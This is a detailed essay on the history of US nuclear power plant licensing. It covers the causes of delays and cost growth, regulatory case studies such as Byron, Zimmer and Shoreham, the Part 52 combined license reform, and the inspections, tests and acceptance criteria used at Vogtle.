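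| Cause of delay during construction | Average months per reactor | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Trouble raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
| Government, including courts and referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Project management | 4.7 | 18% |
| Unexplained (before records began) | 2.3 | 9% |
| Labor | 1.0 | 4% |
| Materials | 1.0 | 4% |

The NRC accounted for only about two of the five months in the government row. Much of the rest came from decisions such as a 1976 vote in Missouri, which stopped utilities from charging customers for unfinished plants and led one utility to defer two reactors.

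These numbers suggest that the regulator did not cause most of the delay before Three Mile Island, but they probably understate its role. The utilities set their own target dates for construction, so a company that allowed time for new rules it expected would show no delay. A delay attributed to one cause could also have had another. A utility short of money had little reason to hurry a safety review, and Ehrlich acknowledged that uncertainty about regulation might have made it harder to borrow, though he concluded that financing depended more on the economy and on state regulators. Most of the financial delays came during the capital shortage of 1974 and 1975.

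### Why the plants cost so much more

A plant can be finished late without costing much more to build, and the record on costs looks worse for the regulator than the record on delays. The most careful statistical study from the period is the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, which covers reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. Adjusted for inflation and including financing, the average cost per kilowatt of capacity rose from about $700 for plants begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75.

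The agency attributed about three-quarters of this increase to "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if the utility could build it instantly at fixed prices. Overnight cost rises when a plant needs more land, labor, materials or equipment. The remaining quarter came from financing charges, longer construction and rising prices for labor and materials. Interest rates were below inflation in five of the years between 1971 and 1981, which limited their effect, but they did raise costs for plants still unfinished after 1981.

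The agency then used regression analysis to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Overnight cost was about 9 percent higher for each year later that a plant's construction began. The agency attributed this increase to the rules in place at the start of construction, whose effect was partly offset by the industry's growing experience. A 1 percent increase in construction time was associated with a 1.2 percent increase in overnight cost. But the agency warned that construction time was a proxy for factors it could not measure, including design changes, retrofits required by new rules, and unproductive labor. It could not separate the effect of changing rules from that of bad management.

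It did find one strong sign that management mattered. Utilities that managed construction themselves built plants for about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside manager, though all of them answered to the same federal regulator. Their costs also fell relative to the others as they gained experience. Some of the gap may exist because the utilities that managed their own construction were the ones that felt capable of it, so hiring an outside manager did not necessarily raise the cost of a given plant by the full difference.

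Coal plants provide another way to test whether general economic conditions explain the rise in nuclear costs, because many of the same utilities built both under the same inflation and interest rates. NRRI (1980), a research institute for state utility regulators, reported that nuclear costs had grown by nearly 18 percent a year over the previous decade and noted that coal plant costs had risen too. But a Harvard-MIT study described in Multinational Monitor (1986) found that nuclear construction costs had risen two to three times faster than those of coal plants between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. General economic conditions cannot explain a difference that large.

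The most widely cited recent figures are in Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, which covers 349 reactors in seven countries. US reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident, and a median construction time 2.2 times as long.

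Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accused Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip of choosing data selectively and including misleading figures on early experimental and demonstration reactors. They also objected that overnight costs leave out interest, a large part of what a slow project costs its owner. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused several measures, such as the trend in actual costs and the gap between estimates and final costs.

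The objection about interest is valid for measuring what nuclear power cost. It matters less for measuring the effect of regulation, since higher interest payments alone cannot explain a rise in overnight cost. A more serious problem is that the comparison puts the slowest projects in the later group. A plant ordered in 1970 and still unfinished in 1979 may have been in trouble for years, and weak demand and expensive credit gave its owner more reasons to go slowly after the accident. The 2.8 figure therefore includes the effects of many other factors as well as the new rules.

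### How much to blame on the rules, and on the two steps

Nordhaus makes the best case against the regulator in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. He argues that US costs jumped twice, each time after a major rule change. The first jump followed the *Calvert Cliffs* decision of 1971, in which a federal appeals court required the AEC to do much fuller environmental reviews. Reactors completed under the resulting rules took over two years longer and cost about 25 percent more. The second followed Three Mile Island. In his view, regulation raised costs mainly through the designs, which grew steadily more complicated to prevent harms too small for anyone to detect. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, calls retroactive safety requirements the best-documented cause of the rise in US costs. He cites a count of the regulator's design and construction guides, which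 rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

Defenders of the rules can point out that many of them responded to real failures, and that some utilities coped with them much better than others. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down plant costs by component and found that "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising labor, contributed over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that. These findings weaken the claim that the rules simply made plants bigger and heavier. But rule changes may still have contributed to the soft costs, because redesigning a plant during construction also takes engineers and supervisors.

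Changing rules were probably a major cause of the rise in cost but a minor cause of the delays before 1979. They surely caused a larger share of the delays after 1979, but none of these studies isolates that share.

Having two licenses instead of one seems to have mattered less. In 1978 the Carter administration proposed letting the NRC issue the operating license together with the construction permit, and Ehrlich estimated that this would save negligible time. A single license would not have prevented the fire at Browns Ferry or kept the NRC from acting on it. Plants that already had both licenses also received expensive backfits, often when they needed the NRC's permission to restart after refueling.

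The two-step system did contribute in other ways. It let utilities start building with about a third of the design done, so new requirements often arrived after the concrete had been poured. It also gave the regulator's staff a point at which a utility would agree to almost any request, and until 1985 they faced no effective requirement to justify those requests.

Ehrlich saw more promise in standard designs that the NRC would approve once and then leave unchanged, which he thought could cut the safety review by 12 to 18 months. But the NRC still listed more than 100 unresolved safety issues and believed that solving over 30 of them could significantly improve safety. Freezing designs would have built those problems into new plants on the assumption that the technology was mature. The CBO published his study in March 1979, the month of the accident at Three Mile Island.

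## 1979–1990: Finished reactors waiting for permission to run

In the years after Three Mile Island, utilities were finishing reactors that had cost billions of dollars, under construction permits that were often at least ten years old. The dissenters in the 1961 Fermi case had predicted that a regulator would find it very hard to refuse permission to run a reactor after so much had been spent on it.

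The NRC issued no final denial of an operating license for a finished power reactor in this period. One of its licensing boards denied a license to the Byron plant in Illinois in January 1984 but approved the plant nine months later. Other finished or nearly finished plants waited years for a license, or never went into service as nuclear plants, because of problems that emerged after the construction permit.

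### Licenses issued, refused and never reached

The NRC brochure's count of 126 operating licenses runs through July 2009, and Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee has received one since. The NRC's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* lists 93 units that companies applied to build under Part 50 and then gave up. Its table shows Perry 2 in Ohio as still waiting for a construction permit, but the NRC's *Order Extending Construction Completion Dates for the Perry Nuclear Power Plant* (1982) extended the deadline in a permit that the unit already held. Counting Perry 2 as permitted raises the number of canceled units with a construction permit from 40 to 41 and lowers the number without one from 53 to 52.

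| Outcome under Part 50 | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Received an operating license (through July 2009) | 126 |
| Refused by a licensing board, then licensed (Byron 1 and 2, also counted above) | 2 |
| Finally refused an operating license | 0 |
| Canceled with a construction permit but no operating license | 41 |
| Canceled before receiving a construction permit | 52 |

The zero rests on two press reports, because the list of cancellations gives the stage each application had reached but no reasons. TIME's *Nuclear Fissures* (1984) called the Byron refusal unprecedented in the commission's history. Many years later, the trade publication Utility Dive reported that the NRC had, for the first time, upheld the denial of a license for a commercial reactor. Construction had not started on that reactor, Calvert Cliffs 3 in Maryland.

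Most of the cancellations were not de facto refusals by the regulator. For 52 of the units, the second review never arose. Of the 41 that had permits, at least 15 were extra units at sites where another reactor did get an operating license, such as Grand Gulf 2 in Mississippi and Hope Creek 2 in New Jersey, so the regulator had accepted those sites and owners. About four-fifths of the 41 cancellations came between 1980 and 1990, after demand forecasts had fallen and utilities had struggled to raise money, as Ehrlich had already found in the 1970s. DNA India, using NRC and Reuters data, reports that utilities held permits for around 95 reactors at the time of Three Mile Island and put 53 of them into service.

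Some cases are harder to classify. According to TIME, the owners of Marble Hill in Indiana gave up in January 1984, with the plant half finished and $2.5 billion spent, because the estimated total had risen from $1.4 billion to at least $7.7 billion. Crews had also failed to repair air pockets in the concrete properly, and fixing bad work is expensive. An owner who expects a long dispute over quality may well cancel before the regulator rules on the license. The number of formal refusals therefore understates the regulator's influence, though nobody can say by how much.

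### Why a late refusal costs more

A hypothetical example shows why a regulator would hesitate to refuse a finished plant. Suppose a plant costs $4 billion to build and is worth $5 billion once it can run. If the regulator refuses before construction, society loses the difference, $1 billion. Halfway through construction, the loss is $3 billion, because stopping still saves $2 billion. Once the plant is finished, the loss is the full $5 billion, because the construction money has already been spent.

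Now suppose the expected harm from running the plant, including the small chance of a bad accident, is $2 billion. On these figures, the regulator should refuse before construction because the plant would do more harm than good. Once the plant is finished, the same regulator with the same evidence should let it run.

Justice Douglas had worried about officials who wanted to rescue an investment, but the example shows that the pressure to approve exists even without that motive. A commissioner who ignored the money already spent, as economists recommend, would still find refusal five times as costly once the plant was built, because a finished plant is worth more than a plan. The law does not allow commissioners to weigh that cost when deciding on adequate protection, but someone has to judge whether a plant provides it, and the judgment is rarely clear-cut.

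The same figures show why utilities seldom fought backfits. If the alternative is no license, the owner gains by making any repair that costs less than $5 billion. If it borrowed the whole $4 billion at 10 percent, each year of delay adds $400 million in interest. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Licensing*, points out that the industry was also at a disadvantage because opponents could stop a reactor from running by winning at either of the two steps.

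### Byron: refused in January, approved in October

Byron's two reactors belonged to Commonwealth Edison of Chicago, which had a reputation as the most experienced nuclear operator in the country. The plant was nearly complete, at a cost of $3.4 billion, when the licensing board refused it a license on January 13, 1984.

The dispute at Byron was about inspectors' qualifications. A utility may let its contractors check construction work, but it remains responsible for the result. In early 1982 an NRC team visited Byron and found that several contractors could not show that their inspectors were qualified. The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1984) describes the team's check of nine inspectors' records at Hatfield Electric, which did the wiring. Three inspectors had no evaluation sheet, one had no record of an examination or work sample, and two had an incomplete justification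 for their level of certification. The team found no serious defects in the plant itself, but nobody knew whether an incompetent inspector had passed bad work.

Commonwealth Edison tried to find out by repeating some of the inspections. It picked every fifth inspector from a list ordered by certification date, added some others, and had properly certified people recheck each one's first 90 days of work. An inspector passed if the second check agreed with at least 95 percent of the original decisions on objective matters, such as dimensions, and at least 90 percent of those on visual weld inspections, which take more judgment.

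The licensing board had only a preliminary report on this program when it ruled. It could have told the company its concerns and waited for the rest. Instead it refused the license, the only such refusal in this period, partly out of fairness to the company, which could appeal a refusal immediately. The board called this the least harsh appropriate remedy. It also said that it did not consider the company incapable of running a proper quality program and that a license might follow later.

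An appeal board within the NRC sent the case back in May. It agreed that the licensing board could not approve the plant while there was real doubt about whether the company had built it properly. But it held that the licensing board could refuse outright only if it found that the company could not cure or overcome the failings, and it had made no such finding. The five commissioners unanimously declined to review this ruling (Chilk, 1984, *ALAB-770*, notice to the parties). Few problems in a finished plant are beyond repair or further checking, so under this test regulators will nearly always delay an unsatisfactory application rather than refuse it.

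The appeal board also rejected the company's suggestion that NRC staff could settle the remaining questions privately, because the local groups opposing the license were entitled to a hearing on the results. *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)* (Fitzgerald, 1985), a memo to the commissioners, attaches the appeal board's final decision, which describes the hearing's findings. Every sampled inspector from the three contractors at issue passed on objective matters, but five failed on the weld inspections from their first 90 days. Four of the five had done no weld inspections after that, so the company checked substitutes, who passed. The fifth failed a second time, and the company rechecked all of that inspector's accessible work.

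Engineers at Sargent & Lundy, the firm that had designed the plant, concluded that none of the faults affected safety. The firm's role made its opinion less independent, but the licensing board examined its methods and accepted them. Commonwealth Edison repaired some of the faults anyway, including all that exceeded the limits in the engineering code for pressure equipment. The licensing board approved the plant on October 16, and on October 31 the NRC licensed the first unit to load fuel and run at up to 5 percent of full power. The NRC granted a full-power license in February 1985.

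The League of Women Voters of Rockford, one of the groups in the case, later told an NRC hearing that nobody would have litigated the quality problems without its lawyer's efforts. NRC inspectors had found the gaps in the records, but the League can reasonably take some credit for the outcome, because the company had to prove in public that its remedy worked.

### Zimmer and Midland: construction quality

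The Zimmer plant in Ohio received its construction permit in 1972. According to the NRC's *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* (1982), the agency investigated allegations about the project in early 1981 and found a major breakdown in the plant's quality program. That April, the agency required the owner, Cincinnati Gas & Electric, to reform the program and start checking the work already done.

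The licensing hearing contributed little. A local group, the Miami Valley Power Project, had proposed eight complaints about construction quality and the company's competence, and the licensing board had used its own authority to take them up. On July 30, 1982, the commissioners ordered the board to dismiss them. The group asked the commissioners to reconsider and petitioned for a halt to construction. On November 12 the commissioners halted construction, partly because they had no assurance that the plant matched its permit. They used their power over the construction permit, which they could use at any time without waiting for the decision on the operating license.

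By then the plant was 97 percent complete, according to *Zimmer conversion is one of a kind*, an article in the trade journal *Electrical World*. The owners had spent $1.7 billion (TIME reported $1.4 billion) and needed another $1.8 billion to meet the NRC's standards. The 97 percent figure was accurate for the construction work but very misleading about the remaining cost, most of which would have gone toward finding and correcting earlier mistakes. Converting the plant to burn coal would cost $1.7 billion.

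Zimmer's owners decided in January 1984 to convert the plant to coal. In March they moved to withdraw the license application, promising to remove the fuel and to cut and cap the main steam and feedwater pipes. They could reuse much of the plant because the reactor had never run and its fuel was unirradiated. In May Keppler (1984), the NRC's regional administrator, accepted the company's plan to end its maintenance and quality programs. The NRC reports that the licensing board allowed the withdrawal on August 29. The agency's table correctly counts Zimmer as a cancellation, but the owners canceled it after the NRC had stopped work and set a standard that would have doubled the cost.

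Consumers Power was building two reactors at Midland, Michigan. In 1978 the company found that the building for the emergency diesel generators was sinking much faster than expected, because contractors had not properly compacted the soil under it. The company and the NRC spent years arguing over repairs to this and other buildings. In January 1984, TIME reported, federal inspectors announced that the floors of one building were full of cracks, and the state's attorney general publicly urged the company to give up. He expected the cost to reach about $6 billion, up from an estimate of $260 million in 1967.

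Consumers Power stopped work that July because it was close to bankruptcy. The plant was about 85 percent complete, the company had spent around $4 billion, and the NRC had not yet ruled on the operating license. The poor soil work had caused much of the financial trouble, though high interest rates and weak demand were hurting every utility with a half-built reactor.

### Diablo Canyon: a fault and a drawing error

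In 1968 Pacific Gas & Electric received a construction permit for the first of two reactors at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast. Three years later two Shell geologists published evidence of the Hosgri fault, which they had found about three miles offshore while surveying for oil. The utility had designed the plant for earthquakes on more distant faults, and eventually had to reanalyze it for much stronger shaking and reinforce parts already in place.

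The two-step system was meant for situations much like this one, except that the new information concerned the site, which nobody could change. The AEC had approved the site in the first review with incomplete knowledge of the seabed, so in the second review regulators could only decide whether reinforcement was enough.

The NRC issued a license for low-power tests in September 1981. Within days, an engineer at the utility noticed that colleagues had used the wrong drawing to calculate earthquake loads on some equipment in the first unit. The two units were partly mirror images, and the drawing showed the second. By then the NRC had spent about eight years reviewing the plant's earthquake resistance without catching the error. It suspended the license in November and made the utility pay outside engineers to verify the design, which led to many more corrections.

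The suspension had some effect beyond California. Keppler sent another utility a letter enclosing the order and documents on Zimmer to use in judging its own quality program. This is modest evidence that a tough decision on one plant could reach other builders, though it does not show that any of them built more carefully.

In April 1984, in the last stage of the case, the commissioners asked the parties whether the plant's emergency plans should allow for an earthquake, which might block the roads during an evacuation, according to the NRC volume of decisions. The regulator could have asked this in 1968. The commissioners ruled that the issue need not delay low-power operation, and later that year they ruled the same for full power. The first unit received its full-power license in November 1984. By then Pacific Gas & Electric had spent more than $5 billion on the two units, and no court,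 state or creditor had stopped them.

### Shoreham and Seabrook: who could evacuate the area

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required a workable emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of each plant. Utilities could not direct traffic or order evacuations themselves, so state and local governments became more important than they had been when the AEC and the NRC issued the construction permits.

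Shoreham, on Long Island, received its construction permit in 1973. LIPA, the public power authority that later took over the plant, dates its completion to 1984 and puts the cost at nearly $5.5 billion, compared with an original estimate of $65 million. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county.

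Shoreham also had a more ordinary technical problem, and the commissioners' handling of it in 1984 is the best direct evidence of how the regulator treated money already spent. The crankshaft of one emergency diesel generator had broken during tests, so the plant lacked a qualified source of backup power on site. The owner, Long Island Lighting, wanted to begin low-power operation without one. The NRC's staff argued that the rules could be read to allow this, but on May 16 the commissioners disagreed and ruled that the company would need a formal exemption, according to the NRC volume. They said the agency should consider the "stage of the facility's life" and any financial hardship, among other things, when deciding whether to grant one. A footnote added that these considerations did not apply to the findings on public health and safety.

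Under the commissioners' approach, the investment could thus affect whether a company could ask for special treatment, but not whether the plant was judged safe. The distinction was sensible in principle, but two of the five commissioners doubted that their colleagues were following it. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wrote that the staff had been trying to "run legal interference for the Company" after a private meeting at which the chairman, Nunzio Palladino, had apparently pressed for a faster decision. Palladino replied that he had only asked why licensing took so long and had not prejudged anything. A federal judge had already halted the low-power hearing because its schedule was too rushed to be fair.

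The NRC licensed Shoreham for low power in 1985. In 1987 it changed its emergency planning rule so that it could approve a utility's own plan where governments refused to cooperate, and in April 1989 it issued a full-power license. By then Shoreham's owner had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar, in return for higher electricity rates and relief from some of its losses. The plant never went into commercial service, because the state had made it more attractive for the owner to give it up. The brief low-power tests had made the reactor radioactive, so the state's Long Island Power Authority had to pay for a nuclear cleanup that the owners of Zimmer had avoided.

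Long before the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire was finished, opponents asked the NRC to hold a hearing on revoking its 1976 construction permit, arguing that people could not evacuate the area in an emergency. The NRC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because the company had not violated its permit and construction itself endangered nobody, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. NRC* (1982). The company could therefore keep spending for years while the most serious objection to the plant remained undecided. In 1984 the same court ruled in another case that the NRC had to offer a hearing on the results of emergency exercises before it issued an operating license, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. Utilities usually held those exercises near the end of construction, so this part of the dispute could only be heard late.

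The first Seabrook reactor was ready in 1986. Part of its emergency zone was in Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, refused that year to submit evacuation plans. The main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, filed for bankruptcy in January 1988. The 1987 rule change allowed the NRC to judge a plan that the utility had prepared for the Massachusetts side, and the NRC issued the full-power license in March 1990. By then the project had cost about $6.5 billion, and the company had canceled the second reactor.

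The 1987 rule is the clearest support in this period for Justice Douglas's prediction. Two finished plants could not meet a safety requirement as utilities had understood it, and the NRC changed the requirement. The NRC had a respectable reason, since Congress had given the decision on nuclear safety to the federal government and a governor should not be able to veto a plant by refusing to plan for emergencies. But it might have felt less need to act if the plants had not yet been built.

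### How much the second review changed

| Plant | What people learned after the permit, and who found it | Progress and cost | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron | Contractors could not show that inspectors were qualified (NRC inspectors) | Nearly complete, $3.4 billion | The regulator, after new checks and repairs |
| Zimmer | Quality program had broken down (NRC, following allegations) | 97% complete, $1.4–1.7 billion | The owners' finances, after the NRC halted work |
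| Midland | Buildings were sinking (the owner) | About 85% complete, about $4 billion | The owner's finances |
| Diablo Canyon | Nearby fault (oil company geologists); wrong drawing (the owner's engineer) | First unit finished, over $5 billion for two | The regulator, after reinforcement and a new design check |
| Shoreham | County would not join in an evacuation plan (local government) | Finished, nearly $5.5 billion | The state, through a deal with the owner |
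| Seabrook 1 | Massachusetts would not submit plans (state government) | Finished, about $6.5 billion | The regulator, after changing its rule |

The regulator behaved roughly as expected from the invented example. It never issued a final refusal, but it made Commonwealth Edison and Pacific Gas & Electric do expensive work before their plants could run, and its demands helped end the Zimmer project. Late review affected these plants mainly through delay and repair costs.

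The main problems came to light through on-site inspections, insiders, geologists looking for oil and other governments. None came to light through NRC staff reading the final safety analysis report, which was supposed to be the center of the second review. The pending license mattered because it gave the regulator a reason and a means to act on what others had found. But these are the most notorious cases of the period, and routine reviews of less troubled plants probably caught many smaller faults in the documents.

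The NRC's staff drew their own lessons from Zimmer, Midland, Marble Hill, Diablo Canyon and a plant in Texas. *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*, a 1984 report to Congress by Altman, Ankrum and Brach, concluded that the root cause of the worst problems was poor management by utilities, some of which had little experience with nuclear construction. The first review had not adequately tested for these weaknesses. The NRC was then slow to react during construction, when mistakes were still cheap to fix, partly because a plant without fuel posed no immediate danger. The same lack of danger had made it reasonable to postpone the second permission.

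Altman and colleagues noted that the NRC could always protect the public by denying an operating license, but thought nobody benefited from leaving an expensive plant's fate uncertain until it was finished. They wanted the agency to examine a company's ability to manage construction before issuing a permit, and to make the permit conditional on the company demonstrating that ability once work began. They also favored more team inspections, regular outside audits, and more complete designs at the start. They did not try to estimate how much the quality problems had affected safety, so their study cannot show whether Zimmer or Midland would have been dangerous to run.

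## 1989–2024: One license before construction, with tests agreed in advance

For years the NRC asked Congress for a law that would let it settle safety questions before construction. Members often asked how much of this needed a law. While working out its answer, the agency came to believe it could do most of what it wanted under the existing Act, and in April 1989 it issued Part 52 as a regulation. In the Federal Register, the NRC gave two aims for the rule, to make plants safer by standardizing their designs and to resolve design issues before construction. It considered safety the more important aim, since it could have resolved issues early simply by combining the two licenses.

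Pressure for reform grew partly because finished plants had waited years for permission to run, and partly because nearly every US reactor was one of a kind. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), these one-off designs made it hard to check any one plant or apply its lessons to the next.

### From an empty site to a fueled reactor

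A company can start with an early site permit, which approves a location before anyone has chosen a reactor for it. The applicant describes the site and sets upper limits on what it might build there, including the number and power of the reactors and their discharges. A later application only has to show that the chosen design fits within those limits. The permit lasts 10 to 20 years. In 1989, New York's attorney general doubted that the NRC could justify approving a site for 20 years, when its earlier site decisions generally held for five. The NRC replied that it already licensed plants, along with their sites, to operate for up to 40 years.

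Separately, a reactor vendor can ask the NRC to certify a standard design. The NRC certifies a design by adding it to its regulations after public comment. The certification lasts 15 years, and utilities can use the design for any number of plants. Most designs have to cover essentially the whole plant except site-specific features, because experience had shown that equipment outside the reactor's systems could make the reactor less safe.

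The NRC expected to require a full-scale prototype for designs not cooled by ordinary water, much as the most cautious advisers on Fermi 1 had wanted in the 1950s. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that vendors would stick to familiar designs to avoid the expense. The NRC thought companies could share the cost and run the prototype commercially.

The combined license covers a particular plant. An application can refer to an early site permit, a certified design, both or neither, and the NRC reviews whatever they leave open. Federal regulations require the application to contain enough information for "a final conclusion on all safety matters" that the NRC has to resolve before licensing, a much stricter requirement than the one for a construction permit. The NRC must hold a hearing, and it writes into the license the ITAAC that the finished plant must satisfy.

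During construction, the company carries out each inspection, test or analysis and sends the NRC a notice when the plant meets the criterion. Vogtle 3 was the first reactor to complete this process. The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document* explains that staff reviewed every notice but inspected only a sample of the work itself. The company had to show that the plant still met a criterion if later repairs or design changes undermined the original result, which happened for three items.

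Once the company reports that it has completed everything on the list, 10 CFR 52.103(g) requires the NRC to decide whether the plant meets all the criteria. This decision is called the 103(g) finding. The NRC's *Finding That the Acceptance Criteria in the Combined License Are Met* (2022) makes this finding for Vogtle 3 in a single sentence. Georgia Power's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022) notes that the company needed no further NRC findings to load fuel or begin startup. After the finding, the ITAAC expire as legal requirements and the license's 40-year term begins.

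| Question | Under Part 50 | Under Part 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the site suitable? | Construction permit | Early site permit or combined license |
| Is the design safe? | In outline at the construction permit, in full at the operating license | Design certification or combined license |
| Are the emergency plans adequate? | Mostly at the operating license | Mostly at the early site permit or combined license |
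| When must the NRC hold a hearing? | Before the construction permit | Before the early site permit and the combined license |
| How does the NRC judge the finished plant? | Against the application, the Act and the rules | Against the criteria in the combined license |
| What can opponents contest before operation? | Most issues that matter to safe operation | Whether the plant meets the criteria, if a failure would endanger the public |
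| Who can bring in new safety information? | Opponents, at the operating license hearing, or the NRC | Opponents, by petition without a right to a hearing, or the NRC |

### What anyone can still contest at the end

Once the NRC resolves an issue under Part 52, it treats that issue as settled at every later stage. Opponents of a plant cannot use the combined license hearing to challenge a certified design, even if they lived far away and had never heard of the design when the NRC certified it.

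In the 1989 rule, the NRC also limited its own power to change a design after certifying it. It could no longer justify a backfit to a certified design just by showing that the benefits outweighed the costs. The rule allowed a change only if adequate protection required it or if the design had failed to comply with the regulations in force when the NRC certified it. The same limits applied to vendors, so a company could not amend its certified design merely to make it cheaper.

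The last chance for a hearing comes shortly before the company loads fuel. Under the eCFR's *§ 52.103 Operation under a combined license*, the NRC announces the planned operation at least 180 days ahead and gives people 60 days to respond. Anyone who wants a hearing must offer evidence that the plant does not or will not meet one of the criteria, and that the specific consequences of that failure would undermine reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The NRC kept this test when it wrote Part 53, according to the eCFR.

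The timing makes it harder for an opponent to get a hearing. Much of the testing takes place near the end of construction, so the opponent may have to predict that the plant will fail a test nobody has run yet. To help opponents do this, the company must explain, 225 days before fuel loading, how it will complete each remaining item. If the NRC grants a hearing, it can let the plant operate in the meantime, provided it has reasonable assurance that this would be safe.

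Someone with a different concern, such as a newly discovered earthquake fault, can petition the NRC to change the license. Before the activity in question begins, the agency must decide whether to act immediately. But it does not have to hold a hearing, and even a successful petition does not stop fuel loading unless the NRC makes its order effective immediately.

Neither Vogtle reactor had a hearing at this final stage, so there is no example of how the NRC would apply the test to a serious challenge.

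### The court case and the 1992 Act

The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an antinuclear group, and others sued over Part 52. In 1990 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit accepted the combined license but struck down the limits on the final hearing and the final finding. The full court reheard the case and upheld the whole regulation in 1992, though four of the ten judges dissented on the final hearing.

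Judge David Sentelle, writing for the majority, agreed that the Atomic Energy Act required the NRC to find that a finished plant would operate in line with the Act, and to offer a hearing before licensing. But he found nothing in the Act that required the agency to hear the same issue twice. The Supreme Court had allowed other agencies to rely on general rules even where the law called for individual hearings. The Social Security Administration, for instance, could use a general guideline on what jobs existed for people with particular disabilities. Opponents with new information could petition the NRC, and the courts could review a refusal.

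Judge Patricia Wald replied that the majority had answered the wrong question. The challengers' lawyer had conceded that the NRC could refuse a hearing on anything people could have raised earlier. The challengers wanted a hearing only when significant new evidence appeared, and the NRC's 1988 draft rule had offered exactly that. Wald thought a petition was a poor substitute for a hearing, because the NRC could deny it without holding one and leave the courts with no record to review.

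She borrowed an example from testimony to Congress. The NRC certifies an untried design in 1991, and ten years later a utility applies to build it near Reno, Nevada. In 2006, while the plant is under construction, new research reveals a serious flaw. Reno residents had no reason to take part in the original proceeding, and now they cannot get a hearing because the utility is building exactly the plant that its license describes.

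Sentelle's argument works well for issues that have not changed, but Wald's is stronger on new evidence, which is the main reason to review a plant a second time. The Browns Ferry fire, Three Mile Island and the fault near Diablo Canyon all changed what regulators knew about plants that already had construction permits. Under Part 52, the NRC could still have responded to each of them, because it can always order a change needed for adequate protection. But the public would have lost its right to a hearing on whether the response was good enough.

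Wald also thought that Congress should make such a large change, and it did so in October 1992, when the Energy Policy Act wrote the combined license into the Atomic Energy Act, along with the two-part test for a final hearing. The U.S. Code requires the criteria in a license to be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, in line with the license and the law. The people who write the criteria therefore have to decide before construction what would count as adequate evidence several years later, and the final finding does not cover anything they leave out.

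### Fukushima and the first combined license

In March 2011, before the NRC had issued any combined licenses, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident provided new safety information while the NRC was reviewing the application for Vogtle 3 and 4, and NRC staff soon recommended changes for US reactors.

The commissioners approved the Vogtle licenses on February 9, 2012, by four votes to one. Chairman Gregory Jaczko dissented because he wanted a binding condition that, before the reactors ran, the company would make all the changes the NRC required in response to Fukushima. The other commissioners thought the agency could impose any necessary changes through its usual procedures.

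They turned out to be largely right. A month later the NRC ordered US plants, including the new Vogtle units despite their combined licenses, to prepare to keep their fuel cool during a prolonged loss of power. It classed this as necessary for adequate protection, so the cost test did not apply. But Jaczko had wanted a guarantee, and the majority's approach left each change to the judgment of future commissioners. The order was also easier for Vogtle to meet because construction was just starting and the design could already cool the reactor for three days without outside power. A similar order for a nearly finished plant could have been far more expensive.

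### One test, from commitment to criterion

Each ITAAC consists of a design commitment, a way of checking it, and a criterion for passing. One ITAAC at Vogtle concerned the paint inside the containment building.

The commitment was that the emergency cooling system would supply the reactor with water in an accident. Some of this water would collect at the bottom of the building and flow back to the reactor through screens. Flakes of paint could clog the screens, so the license required the company to inspect the paint or the records of what it had used. To pass, the dried paint had to weigh at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. Water weighs about 62, so flakes of such paint should sink before they reach the screens. If the company used lighter paint, it had to produce a report showing that water would not carry the flakes along.

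*10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024), an NRC review of the experience at Vogtle and V.C. Summer, says the NRC found a batch of paint with a density of 99.88 pounds per cubic foot, about a tenth of a percent below the requirement. The difference surely had no effect on whether the paint would sink, but the company had to analyze the batch and write a report, which the NRC then had to review.

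An opponent could not have obtained a hearing over this paint, because the shortfall posed no danger. But the NRC could not simply ignore even a trivial failure, so the company still had to resolve it before loading fuel.

Other criteria had similar problems. One required the company to use nitrogen in a test of a water tank. The plant's nitrogen system was not ready, and compressed air would have worked equally well, but the company needed a license amendment to use it. Another required an inspection of sensor cables in their final position before the company loaded fuel, but the company could install the cables only after loading fuel. The NRC amended the license to remove the contradiction.

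Vague wording also caused trouble. The company read a criterion on barriers against intruders as requiring it to check the barriers' layout, while the NRC also expected proof that the barriers worked. The company and the NRC discovered the disagreement only during an inspection, and the company did the extra testing.

The same process also caught real defects. The NRC found that racks for Vogtle 3's safety-related batteries did not match the approved design, but rated the problem as very low in safety significance. In a later inspection report, the NRC (2021) described apparent violations involving the separation of electrical cables and the supports that carry them. Plants keep the cables of backup systems apart so that one fire cannot disable them all, a central lesson of Browns Ferry. The agency preliminarily rated one of these findings as low to moderate in significance.

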